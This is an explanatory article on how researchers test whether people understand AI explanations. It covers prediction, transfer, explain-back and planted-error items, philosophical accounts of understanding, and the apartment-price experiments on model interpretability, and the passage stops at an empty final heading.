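# Measuring Whether a Person Understood an AI Explanation

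## What it means to test understanding of an AI explanation

An AI explanation is anything given to a person to help them understand an AI system's output, behaviour or discovery, such as a paragraph of text, a rule, a set of similar past cases or a coloured map laid over an X-ray. The research field that designs these explanations is called explainable AI (XAI). It developed around systems that nobody can understand by reading their code, such as neural networks that classify medical images or rank job applicants, and it now also covers language models that write out reasons for their answers.

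A reader can find an explanation clear and still be unable to use it. A comprehension test checks for this by giving people a task with checkable answers that they should do better at if they understood the explanation. Tests on people are fairly rare. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that most XAI work in computer science scores explanations by computation alone, for instance by estimating how closely an explanation matches the model's workings.

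### Kinds of explanation

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an AI system's output. If a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, the scores for one refused applicant might be 0.6 for yearly repayments, 0.3 for income and 0.1 for length of employment. LIME and SHAP are common methods for computing such scores. For images, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the regions that mattered most.

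The bank could instead publish a rule, which gives the conditions for an output. For example, the rule could be to approve applicants if their income is at least three times their yearly repayments, unless they missed a payment in the past year.

Explanation by example relies on comparison. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes a system that detects a cancerous mass in a scan and justifies the finding by showing earlier scans with the same diagnosis. A feature attribution for the same scan would highlight the suspicious region. With examples, the reader has to work out what the scans have in common, which is harder for a student than for a consultant.

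A language model can also explain in words how it reached an answer. Asked why it recommended refusing a loan, it might write that repayments take up too much of the applicant's income. This self-explanation reads like a colleague's reasons, but it may not match the computation that produced the answer. *A Taxonomy for Design and Evaluation of Prompt-Based Natural Language Explanations* (2025), from the National Research Council Canada, is a checklist for people who design or evaluate such explanations.

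Other explanations are lessons about the subject matter, with little about how the AI works. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had people choose the best age for each of a series of imaginary retirees to claim Social Security, the US state pension. The researchers used a calculator to find the best ages and wrote explanations to go with them. Such a lesson might point out that waiting raises the monthly payment, so a person who will live long gains by claiming late.

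### The explanation, the system and the subject

Someone who reads the bank's rule may understand the explanation, the system or the subject, and understanding one does not guarantee understanding the others. Understanding the explanation means knowing what the rule implies, such as that an applicant whose income is exactly three times the repayments gets the loan, but not if they have missed a payment. Understanding the system means knowing what the software will do with an application. If the software also marks down certain postcodes, which the published rule omits, a reader who understands the rule perfectly will still mispredict some decisions. Understanding the subject, here lending, means knowing which applicants would repay. A reader could predict every decision the software makes without knowing this.

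*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the difference between system and subject. For a loan application X, let f(X) be the true answer to whether the person would repay, and g(X) the model's output. The model errs wherever f(X) ≠ g(X). A person has some approximation of f, g and the model's errors, and an experiment measures understanding by how closely the person's answers match one of these three. Asking people to guess the model's output tests their understanding of g, while having them make the final decision with the AI's help tests their understanding of f. A loan officer mostly needs to understand f, while a refused applicant may care more about g and its errors, which are grounds for appeal.

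Chen and colleagues prove that explanations derived from the model can improve people's understanding of g, but cannot improve their understanding of f or of the errors without assumptions about what people already know about the task. Such an explanation carries information about g, so a reader needs independent knowledge of lending to notice when g is wrong. When the model is right, as with the pension calculator, learning g also teaches the reader f. Similarly, *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found benefits less often in tasks about the image than in tasks about the AI.

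Studies can also measure whether people understood the explanation itself. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) gave 122 people explanations of recommendations, each made of the same six sentences in a different order. When the order followed the way a participant had organised information in earlier written answers, 86.5% of answers to comprehension questions were correct. The figure was 66.0% when the order was based on another person's answers, 63.9% when it was based on the average of the other participants, and 73.0% when a language model chose it. The study detected no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation, so comprehension can change a good deal without a detectable change in how people act on the advice.

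Baer and colleagues found a similar gap between using an explanation and knowing the system. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B, with a heatmap over the stretch it had supposedly used. A peak in the relevant stretch meant A and a valley meant B, but participants had to discover this. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the AI's class for 20 more. Of the 51 people whose heatmaps were fully accurate, 23 got at least 16 right. Only 12 of those 23 could name the rule; nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. A single open question at the end of the session cannot show whether the other eleven had learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct picture of the AI, or had the right picture but could not put it into words.

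### From recall to use

Recall is reproducing or recognising what was in an explanation, without having to use it. For the loan rule, a recall question would be "How many times yearly repayments must income be?" A reader can answer "three" and still be unable to process an application. Multiple choice makes recall easier, because people can guess the answer or recognise one they could not have produced. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 70 job seekers and personnel staff understood a dashboard of fairness measures. Factual questions carried 16% of the marks, questions about what the dashboard would show carried 36%, and explanations in the participant's own words carried 48%.

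Perceived understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understood, for example agreement on a seven-point scale with "I understand how the bank decides". It is easy to collect, and researchers sometimes report it as actual understanding. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which people rated LIME or SHAP charts as more understandable with a written summary than without one. The paper concludes that the summary "significantly enhanced user comprehension", though the survey collected only ratings. Verheyden and colleagues found a rank correlation of just 0.26 between ratings and test scores.

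People show that they understand an explanation by what they can do with it. Philosophers dispute the definition of understanding, but for practical purposes *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a set of abilities. Recognising what a piece of information means is the most basic, and predicting, intervening and explaining are more advanced. Most comprehension tests are one of four types: prediction, transfer, explain-back and planted errors. The loan rule can supply a test question for each type, with the recall question for comparison.

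| Test | Item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How many times yearly repayments must income be? | Three |
| Prediction, new case | Income 40,000, repayments 12,000, no missed payment. What does the system decide? | Approved |
| Prediction, changed case | The same applicant, but with a payment missed four months ago. | Refused |
| Transfer problem | An applicant earns 45,000, already repays 9,000 a year and has missed nothing. How much more could she repay each year and still get a loan? | 6,000 |
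| Explain-back | Tell a new colleague, in your own words, how the system decides. | Marked with a key |
| Planted error | Check this reasoning: "30,000 covers repayments of 11,000, so approved." | Wrong: the rule requires 33,000 |

Prediction tests measure simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict an AI system's outputs. Predicting the output for a new input is forward simulation, and predicting it for a changed version of a known case is counterfactual simulation. The first applicant in the table needs an income of 36,000 and has 40,000, so the correct prediction is "approved", but a person who believes only that high earners get loans will also give that answer. An applicant with an income of 60,000 and repayments of 21,000 makes a better item, because the rule requires 63,000 and a person with the cruder belief will answer wrongly. The missed payment tests whether the reader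 understood the exception, since someone who remembers the multiple but has forgotten the word "unless" will get that item wrong.

To solve a transfer problem, a person must apply the explained idea, because repeating the explanation is not enough. Here the reader has to work backwards from the rule: 45,000 divided by three allows 15,000 in repayments, of which 9,000 are already committed, leaving 6,000. Another item could ask what an applicant with a high income and a payment missed four months ago should do to get a loan. The correct answer is to wait eight months without missing another payment; a pay rise will not help. Failure on such items is harder to interpret than success, because a person may understand the rule and still make a mistake in the division.

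In explain-back, which some researchers call teach-back, the person restates the explanation and a marker scores the account. A key for the loan rule could award one point for each of these:

- the system compares income with yearly repayments;
- income must be at least three times repayments;
- a missed payment in the past year leads to refusal;
- it does so whatever the income.

The answer "Triple what you repay in a year. If you earn less than that, or you missed a payment in the last twelve months, it's a no" earns all four points. "They check that you earn enough and pay on time" sounds as confident, but a strict marker would give it nothing and a lenient one perhaps a point. Studies therefore have two people mark the same answers independently and report how closely they agree. Verheyden and colleagues did this for a tenth of their answers, and on one question they also took off half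 a mark for false statements. Marking with a key can't identify someone who has memorised the sentence and swapped in a few synonyms, so explain-back can end up testing recall.

A planted error is a mistake that researchers put into an explanation or a model to see whether people find it. The sentence about 30,000 and 11,000 looks like a correct application of the rule, so only a reader who does the multiplication will find the error. Some test items must be free of errors, because otherwise a person who objects to everything would get full marks. A reader may also miss an error because they didn't check, rather than because they didn't understand.

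### How to read a score

Suppose people who read the loan rule get 80% of yes/no prediction items right. The chance level, the score that guessing would produce, is 50% if approvals and refusals are equally common, and 25% if each item has four options. But if 80% of the test applicants qualify, a person who always answers "approved" scores 80% without knowing the rule. Guessers are also more likely to score high on a short test. About one in 18 gets eight or more right on ten balanced yes/no items, but only about one in 170 gets 16 or more right on 20 items, so luck cannot explain the 23 high scorers among Baer and colleagues' 51 participants.

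The test cases also have to be new. If the explanation used the applicant with 40,000 and 12,000 as an illustration, a person could answer correctly about her from memory. Shymanski and colleagues gave people ten practice scenarios, then ten different ones without the explanations or the sidebar of definitions. Baer and colleagues hid only the AI's decision during the test. They left the heatmap on the screen because they wanted to know whether people could read it.

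A test can be too easy to show whether an explanation helped. If every applicant either earns ten times her repayments or earns far too little to make them, nearly everyone taking the test scores close to 100%, and even a good explanation can barely raise scores. This is a ceiling effect. The opposite, where nearly everyone fails, is a floor effect. Verheyden and colleagues tested their questions beforehand to avoid both, and median scores in their study were about 40% before people used the dashboard and 43% after.

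The value of the 80% score as evidence depends mostly on the no-explanation baseline, the score of people who had the same examples and time but no explanation. People can answer many items correctly using common sense about lending and a handful of sample decisions. If the baseline group scores 78%, the difference is only two points, or less than half an item on a test of 20. With 50 people in each group and a standard deviation of about 15 points in individual scores, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from roughly −4 to +8 points, so the explanation may have had no effect or even lowered scores. If the baseline group had scored 52%, the same 80% would be impressive. An average can also hide a real effect. If a tenth of the items involve a missed payment and the explanation raises scores only on those, from 50% to 70%, the overall gain is again two points, and only a breakdown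 by type of item would reveal the effect.

Some studies give the control group an empty explanation, which is worded like a reason but has no content, on the theory that people respond well to being given any reason at all. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) reports this proposal alongside the more usual no-explanation group. The choice of control can change a study's conclusion. In the pension experiment, with 63 people in each group, those who received useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than those who received empty ones (p = 0.0025), but the difference from people who received no explanation was not significant (p = 0.07). On a second measure, the bonus money people earned for accuracy, the group with useful explanations did better than both other groups.

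Baer and colleagues had no group that saw the curves without a heatmap. When the heatmap covered only 55% of the right stretch, participants averaged 52.5%, close to guessing. The heatmaps may have carried no usable information, or they may have drawn attention away from the peak or valley that mattered. Without the comparison group, we can't tell which. This omission is common. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 607 XAI papers with user studies and list missing baselines and missing placebo explanations among the field's most widespread faults.

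## How philosophical accounts of understanding become test questions

A comparison group can show that an explanation raised people's scores, but whether those scores measure understanding depends on the questions and on what understanding is. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) point out that XAI aims to improve understanding, yet researchers rarely investigate the concept itself. Philosophers have long debated it, and several of their accounts are specific enough to turn into test questions.

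### Hills's six abilities

Much of the argument relies on a case that Emily Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding: not know-how*, adapts from earlier work. A man comes home to find his house on fire. The fire marshal tells him that sparks from a box of old 9-volt batteries started it, and that tape across the top would have prevented them. The man knows roughly how batteries work, so he can see how the fire began and what would have prevented it. He tells his young daughter only that old batteries caught fire. She now knows the cause and can name it, but she doesn't know how a battery could burn down a house.

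In "Understanding Why" (2016), the philosopher Alison Hills describes what the daughter lacks as control over the relation between a fact, p, and the reason for it, q. Someone with that control has six abilities, and a question about the loan rule can test each one. Suppose the bank's system refuses Ana a loan. She earns 40,000, repays 15,000 a year and has missed no payments, but the rule requires an income of 45,000.

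| Ability | Item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | The bank writes that Ana's income is less than three times her yearly repayments. Which two things did the system compare? | Her income and three times her repayments |
| Explain why p in one's own words | Tell Ana why the system refused her, without using the bank's sentence. | Marked with a key |
| Conclude p from q | Ana's income is less than three times her repayments. What does the system decide? | Refused |
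| Conclude a similar p′ from a similar q′ | Ben earns 50,000, repays 18,000 and has missed nothing. What does the system decide? | Refused: the rule requires 54,000 |
| Give q when told p | The system refused Ana. Here is her file, with her age, job, address, income and debts. Why? | Her income is too low for her repayments |
| Give q′ when told p′ | The system refused Carl, who earns 60,000 and repays 10,000. Why? | He missed a payment in the past year |

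Existing tests cover the list unevenly. Munduku and Negre's comprehension questions tested whether people could follow an explanation, and Verheyden and colleagues gave nearly half their marks to explanations in the participant's own words. Prediction tests, such as Baer and colleagues' test with 20 new curves, measure whether a person can work out a new outcome from a new reason. Researchers have little use for the item about Ana's decision, because anyone who has read her letter remembers the answer.

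Test questions that start from the outcome are rarer, though Baer and colleagues' closing question about the AI's pattern comes close. Carl's case is the hardest of the six. The reader has to see that his income is ample, rule out the reason that applied to Ana, and infer a fact that nobody has mentioned. A person who can only apply the rule from facts to outcome won't be able to do this. Hills's list doesn't include finding a fault in an explanation or working out what Ana should change.

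According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, Hills treats each ability as necessary, although she allows that people have them to different degrees and that some cases may require others. This makes a total score misleading. A person who answers five of the six items perfectly but can't answer the one about Carl gets 83%, yet on a strict reading of Hills she doesn't understand why the system refused him. A test that followed Hills closely would report each ability separately and give the most weight to the lowest score.

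### Three other accounts and their evidence

According to the philosopher of science Henk de Regt, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, is consistent and rests on an intelligible theory. An intelligible theory is roughly one whose qualities make it easy for them to use. A theory T passes his test of intelligibility if scientists "can recognize qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations", as de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*.

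For the loan rule, an item could be: "An applicant's income and repayments both double. Does the decision change?" A reader who has seen that the rule depends on a ratio answers "no" at once. Items of this type should leave out figures, because a reader could use them to calculate the answer instead. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. Passing is evidence that the theory is intelligible to that person, but someone who fails may understand it in another way. For example, some astrophysicists follow a simulation by picturing how the star evolves, while others want a written derivation.

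De Regt and colleagues compared nine disciplines and concluded that the criterion's reference to theories is too restrictive. Neuroscientists, for instance, build models that rely on almost no fundamental theory. They favour Daniel Kostić and Kareem Khalifa's 2025 suggestion to replace "theory" with "representation". This makes the criterion easier to apply to AI explanations, because a loan rule or a heatmap is not really a theory. In one of their examples, engineers look at a coloured map of the stresses in a building, which is close to a heatmap, and reason about the building's critical areas.

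Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one can manipulate in useful ways, including correcting small mistakes in it and using it to judge similar cases. A tester could say that the bank now counts rent as a repayment, then ask which of last month's approved applicants the system would now refuse. A person who has only memorized the rule's wording may struggle to adapt it.

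On Wilkenfeld's account, context determines how much a person must grasp to count as understanding something. A student may count as understanding a topic in an introductory history class but not among experts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. Adam Carter objects that a more demanding setting is a reason to attribute less understanding, not to deny it altogether. Carter's view suits testing better because researchers can publish a score and let the people who rely on it set the threshold.

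A more serious difficulty is that people can manipulate a false representation as fluently as a true one. Someone who believes the bank decides by job title could answer every question consistently and still get many wrong. In *Muddy understanding*, Wilkenfeld (2017) treats accuracy and ability as independent standards for judging understanding. A prediction test can record both by checking how well a person's answers match the system's and how well they fit a single rule, right or wrong.

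Khalifa, Paulina Sliwa and others hold that understanding why something happened is knowing what explains it. Sliwa would say that the father understands the fire better because he knows more about why it happened. For Amber Riaz, full understanding includes knowing why slightly different cases call for different judgements. On this view, the evidence of understanding is correct answers about explanations, provided they come from knowledge and not guesswork. According to Speith and colleagues, Khalifa also counts the ability to evaluate competing explanations as part of understanding. If one clerk blames Ana's income and another her age, a tester could ask which past decisions would help show which clerk is right. A good answer is the approval of an applicant of Ana's age.

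Hills replies that knowing facts, however many, doesn't guarantee the ability to connect them. A reader might learn from a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, yet still be unable to draw the connection. Both sides could test the reader by asking about another cat. If the reader fails, Hills and Sliwa would both mark the answer wrong, though Hills would attribute the failure to a missing ability and Sliwa to a missing piece of knowledge.

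### From accounts to tests

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, turn de Regt's account into a framework for scoring; de Regt is a co-author. They judge how far a person or machine understands a phenomenon by three things:

- how complete its representation of the phenomenon is, which what-questions test;
- whether it can produce consistent explanations that fit the evidence, which why-questions test;
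- how wide a range of correct inferences it can draw about changed circumstances, which "w-questions" test (what if things had been different, or what would happen if).

For a weight bouncing on a spring, a what-question could ask for the period, the time one bounce takes. A why-question could ask why a heavier weight bounces more slowly. Barman and colleagues suggest two w-questions. One asks about changing the spring's stiffness, which is a variable in the model. The other asks what happens if the spring breaks. The formula for the period would then no longer apply, so this question tests whether the person knows the explanation's limits.

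The score is a weighted count of correct answers. A reviewer objected that w-questions alone would be enough, since anyone who can answer them can also explain. Barman and colleagues agree that this follows, but they keep the other levels so that the test can identify people who can explain but cannot yet reason about changes. Baer and colleagues' results cast some doubt on whether answering w-questions implies being able to explain, because many people who predicted well could not state the AI's rule. However, predicting new curves is not quite the same as predicting the effect of a change.

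Barman and colleagues recommend guarding against memorised answers by keeping answers off the internet and varying the comparison in why-questions. For example, a test could ask why the system refused Ana but approved Dora, who has the same repayments and earns 50,000. The answer is that Dora earns more. The test could then ask why the system refused Ana but approved Eva, who earns the same as Ana and repays 10,000. The answer is that Eva owes less. Someone who has memorised one sentence about Ana cannot give both answers without working out what differs.

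Barman and colleagues also propose a way to test teaching, which matters when people learn from an AI system. They start from a test in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022). A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions each separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher counts as having understood the theory. Barman and colleagues object that a teacher who understands could fail because the student is slow, and that a teacher and student who are equally wrong would pass. The outcome also depends on the referee.

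Barman and colleagues instead test the student before and after the lesson, using different questions on the same material. They test the teacher separately. The design recalls the AI researcher Donald Michie's demand that a machine be able to teach people what it has learned. The design still needs a control group, because students may score higher on the second test if the first gave them practice or if the second is easier.

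The 2024 paper contains no finished test and no results from participants. According to the notes for a November 2025 interview with de Regt on the podcast Brain Inspired, he and his colleagues had begun studying whether such a benchmark could exist.

Speith and colleagues, who write specifically for XAI, group the relevant abilities into six clusters: recognising, predicting, intervening, explaining, assessing and designing. Assessing means noticing when an output or another aspect of the system is inadequate, and designing means being able to specify a suitable system from its components. They then show that earlier user studies tested most of these abilities. In the study that introduced LIME, people had to choose between equally accurate classifiers that relied on different strategies (assessing), find the source of a classifier's failure (explaining) and improve a classifier (intervening).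 In a study by Piltaver and colleagues, people worked out a decision tree's output for a given input and which values they would have to change to alter it. Speith and colleagues knew of no empirical test of designing.

Their main example is an AI system that ranks job applicants. April, a rejected applicant, needs to assess whether a protected attribute such as her sex influenced the result. An auditor also needs to predict whether the system's decisions as a whole will stay fair. Neither needs to be able to build the system. A person can also have a harder ability but lack an easier one. For instance, they may be able to explain an output but not know enough about hiring to judge whether it was appropriate. Combining everything into one score, as Barman and colleagues do, would hide this gap. For most AI explanations, it makes more sense to start from what the reader has to do, as Speith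 and colleagues recommend, and then borrow question types from Barman and colleagues.

Two newer proposals also support using specific tests. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, ties one kind of understanding to skills. Unlike abilities in general, skills are task-specific and learnable, and people have some control over when they use them. If he is right, a high score for predicting loan decisions may be weak evidence that a person can contest one. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) lists critical assessment, the ability to challenge a claim and if necessary reject it, separately from the ability to explain it. Planting errors for people to find is an obvious way to test critical assessment.

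### Is understanding a kind of know-how?

Sullivan accepts that understanding involves abilities, but she objects when Hills and others conclude from this that understanding is know-how. She thinks this confuses different kinds of ability. Some are automatic, such as seeing that a traffic light is red or taking in a sentence. Others involve judgement, as when a detective decides which source to trust. Others are bodily, such as centring clay on a potter's wheel, which a person may be unable to do however many instructional videos they watch.

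She then works through Hills's list of abilities. Following an explanation requires only comprehending sentences. Explaining in one's own words means answering a why-question, which she compares to answering whether batteries caused the fire. Drawing a conclusion takes the kind of judgement the detective uses. Ordinary knowledge of facts already involves all of this, so the abilities give no reason to think understanding is know-how.

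The comparison is least convincing for explaining in one's own words. Sullivan imagines the daughter telling a friend that 9-volt batteries are made differently and sometimes spark. When the friend asks why the difference causes sparks, the girl doesn't know. Sullivan takes her first answer as evidence that a simple explanation needs little more than language. The example also gives a tester good reason to ask the friend's question. One can also reply that coming to understand something gives a person a new ability, which a before-and-after test looks for, whereas learning a fact uses abilities she already had.

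Sullivan's argument does not change the test questions, because she disputes only the nature of the abilities. She also distinguishes a reliable ability from a lucky success, which matters more for scoring. A beginner who fiddles with clay may happen to produce a vase, but a potter can do it again, even when air bubbles make the clay hard to centre. One correct answer may also be luck. To show a reliable ability, a person has to succeed on several items that differ in more than the numbers they use.

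### Memorised rules and hidden understanding

People can also pass a test by rote. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes students who memorise a textbook and pass the exam, then fail on related but distinct problems. The paper connects this to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Barman and colleagues would assess what the agent can do, regardless of its internal mechanism. That position is easier to defend when the questions are new and varied. A clerk who has memorised the loan rule will get Ben's case right by arithmetic, but may fail on Carl's case or the question about doubling.

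*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) instead separates what understanding is from what indicates it. A person understands a domain if she has a mental model that captures its structure and helps her predict and compress its data. The most direct evidence that she has such a model, M, is that she predicts new data accurately. In symbols, M keeps L(D_future | M) small, where L(D_future | M) is the length of the description still needed for future data once M is available.

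Code lengths from information theory illustrate the idea. Recording an outcome that someone predicted with probability P takes −log₂ P bits. Recording 20 loan decisions therefore takes 20 bits if someone guesses at 50% each time, but only about 1.5 bits if they give each correct decision a probability of 95%. A memorised list of old decisions predicts those cases perfectly, but it compresses nothing and doesn't help with a new applicant, whereas the loan rule is short and covers every applicant.

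Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, argue that it is unreasonable to require novel predictions even for ideal understanding. Testers can still use predictions as evidence, as long as they don't treat a failed prediction as proof that the person did not understand.

A person may also understand something without showing it. Christoph Kelp imagines an agent who knows everything, and so seems to understand everything, but is entirely passive, drawing no inferences and making no predictions. If the example works, understanding does not require manipulating representations. Defenders of Wilkenfeld's view can reply that the example begs the question by assuming that knowing every proposition amounts to understanding.

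Sullivan agrees with critics of Hills that someone without language could understand, which is a reason not to require an explanation in words. She also borrows from the philosopher Ernest Sosa the idea that people can use a skill only in the right condition and situation, so a sleeping potter still has the skill. A tired participant may likewise understand the loan rule and fail the test. Researchers can make this less likely by providing a calculator and by testing the same idea with both a choice between outcomes and a written answer.

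### Simplified and false explanations

Knowledge requires truth, but philosophers disagree over whether understanding does. Søndergaard quotes a description of this as one of the field's most hotly debated questions. Catherine Elgin, in *True Enough* (2017), argues that a false but well-chosen simplification can contribute to understanding. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law helps people see why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. Barman and colleagues add that if understanding required truth, much of past and present science would not have provided any understanding.

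Jonathan Kvanvig takes a middle position. He holds that a person can understand a subject while having some false minor beliefs about it, as long as their central beliefs are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty of saying what makes a belief central.

AI explanations face the same problem, because many of them simplify. Suppose the bank's system requires 3.1 times the yearly repayments, and the published explanation rounds this to three. If 2% of applicants fall between the two thresholds, a reader who trusts the explanation still predicts 98% of decisions correctly. On Elgin's view, she may understand the system well. But the explanation misleads the applicants in the gap, who will think the system has made a mistake. A test with randomly chosen applicants would include few of these cases, so the error would barely affect scores. To find out whether a simplification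 is harmless, researchers should report scores for borderline cases separately and ask readers where they expect the explanation to fail.

### The feeling of understanding

Scientists and laypeople treat the satisfying sense that an explanation has made things clear as a sign that the explanation is good. In "Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding" (2002), J. D. Trout argues that this sense comes partly from two well-documented biases. People are overconfident about what they know, and once they have learned an outcome, they overestimate how well they could have predicted it. People usually hear an explanation together with the outcome it explains, so hindsight can make even a poor explanation feel obvious. Physicians who attributed illness to an imbalance of humours presumably had the same feeling. For Trout, the feeling is a valid cue only when the explanation is accurate,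 and a person cannot tell from the feeling whether the explanation is accurate.

In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, the philosopher Mark Newman places Trout and de Regt at opposite ends of a spectrum, but they agree that the feeling of understanding is not what matters. Barman and colleagues, including de Regt, consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. They cite the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain everyday things. Trout's argument would lead one to expect the weak correlation that Verheyden and colleagues found between ratings and test scores.

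Hindsight also makes the order of a test important. If participants see that the system refused Ana and then say whether they would have expected it, many will say yes. Asking for the prediction before revealing the decision removes that source of error.

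## The apartment-price experiments on predicting a model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) reports four experiments on New York apartment prices, with 3,800 participants in total. Participants were asked to predict a model's output before seeing it, and then to judge whether the output was right. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data.

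### One model, four displays

Participants saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, total rooms, floor area, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and a school. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results, predicted the price. Its simpler version used only two of the facts:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

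For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, the formula gives $1,015,000. The screen showed predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, so participants saw $1.0 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

The researchers also built an eight-feature version with the same multipliers for bathrooms and floor area. With one exception described below, they chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so they could change the display without changing the predictions. Some people saw the two-feature model and others saw the eight-feature model. Half of each group saw a "clear" model, with its multipliers on the screen, and the other half saw a black box, which showed the facts the model used but not the multipliers. This made four groups, and a fifth had no model.

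Everyone began with ten practice apartments. For each one, people with a model saw its prediction, guessed the sale price and then learned the real price. The black-box groups therefore had the same examples as the clear groups and lacked only the multipliers, which makes them a good no-explanation baseline. Twelve new apartments followed, without feedback. Each took three steps:

1. Guess what the model will predict.
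2. See the model's prediction and rate how likely it is to be right.
3. Guess what the apartment actually sold for, with the answer from step 1 and the model's prediction still on the screen.

Let m be the model's prediction, u_m the person's guess at that prediction, and u_a their guess at the sale price. The simulation error is |m − u_m|, so a small error means the person can predict the model. The deviation is |m − u_a|. On ten ordinary apartments, a small deviation means the person followed the model, which was usually wise. The last two apartments were unusual and the model priced them far too high, so a large deviation on these was supposed to show that the person had noticed and corrected the mistake.

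### Predicting the model and following it

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments, with the error in the sale price measured against what each apartment really sold for:

| Display | People | Simulation error | Deviation from the model | Error in the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | 248 | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
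| Clear, eight features | 247 | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | 247 | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | 256 | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | 252 | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the clear two-feature model predicted it best (p < 0.001). Seeing the multipliers reduced the simulation error for that model by more than a third. But people who saw eight multipliers were the worst at predicting the model, even though they could have calculated its answer from what they saw. Few people will add up eight products for each apartment. Many of those who saw only two multipliers seem not to have done the calculation either, because anyone who did would have had almost no simulation error.

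The researchers had also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black box with eight features, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Following the two-feature model more closely would have made people's predictions more accurate. The apartment data in an earlier version of the paper imply that its formula was off by about $178,000 on average for these ten apartments, a smaller error than any group's. People with a model did much better than people without one, but they lost part of the benefit by adjusting its predictions.

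People shown the clear two-feature model rated its predictions as more likely to be right than people shown the eight-feature black box rated theirs, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the two-feature group did not follow its model's predictions any more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in ratings was no longer significant.

### The overpriced apartments

Both unusual apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which raised their predicted prices because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million and the eight-feature model at $1.10 million. It was the only apartment that the two models priced differently. The researchers invented apartment 12, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula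 gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. The researchers always showed these two apartments last because people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people who could see the formula to be better at catching these mistakes, although their preregistered hypothesis allowed for a difference in either direction. These people were worse at it. On average, the two groups with a clear model valued apartment 12 at $1.38 million and $1.48 million, and the two black-box groups valued it at $1.25 million and $1.36 million. Showing the multipliers had a significant effect (p = 0.003).

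For apartment 11, the groups' deviations from the model did not differ significantly, but people with a clear model guessed further from the real price than people with a black box (p < 0.001). These results may differ because the researchers measured deviation as an absolute difference, which ignores direction. If the model predicts $1.2 million, guesses of $800,000 and $1.6 million both deviate by $400,000, though only the lower guess corrects the model's overestimate. The researchers fixed this in their fourth experiment by using a signed difference. People without any model came closest to the real price of apartment 11, which suggests that seeing the model's figure raised everyone else's guesses.

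Apartment 12 has a different weakness as a test item, which is that it never existed and so has no sale price. Such a small apartment is surely not worth $1.05 million, even with three bathrooms, but nobody can say how low a good guess would be. Prices in the neighbourhood varied a lot. A real one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 788 square feet sold for $1.17 million, far more than apartment 11, which was only slightly smaller and had an extra bathroom. The result for apartment 11 is therefore more direct evidence that the formula made people less accurate.

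The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case unfamiliar New York prices had confused participants. This time the researchers predicted in advance that people with a clear model would correct its mistakes less, and for apartment 12 they did (p < 0.001). For apartment 11 the difference in deviation was again not significant (p = 0.069), but the groups with a clear model again estimated the price less accurately.

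The main lesson for anyone designing a comprehension test is that predicting a model and noticing its mistakes are separate abilities, and a display can improve one while harming the other. Someone who has learned that each bathroom adds $350,000 will predict $1.5 million for apartment 12 and get full marks for simulation. To see that the price is absurd, she has to set the formula aside and think about who would want three bathrooms and one bedroom. Black-box participants tended to guess too low when predicting the model's price for the unusual apartments, apparently because they assumed it would allow for the odd layout. Their guesses were closer to what the apartments were worth than the model's prices were. Researchers who measured only simulation would have judged the clear two-feature display the best of the four, and missed that it made people worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

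### Why seeing the formula made people worse

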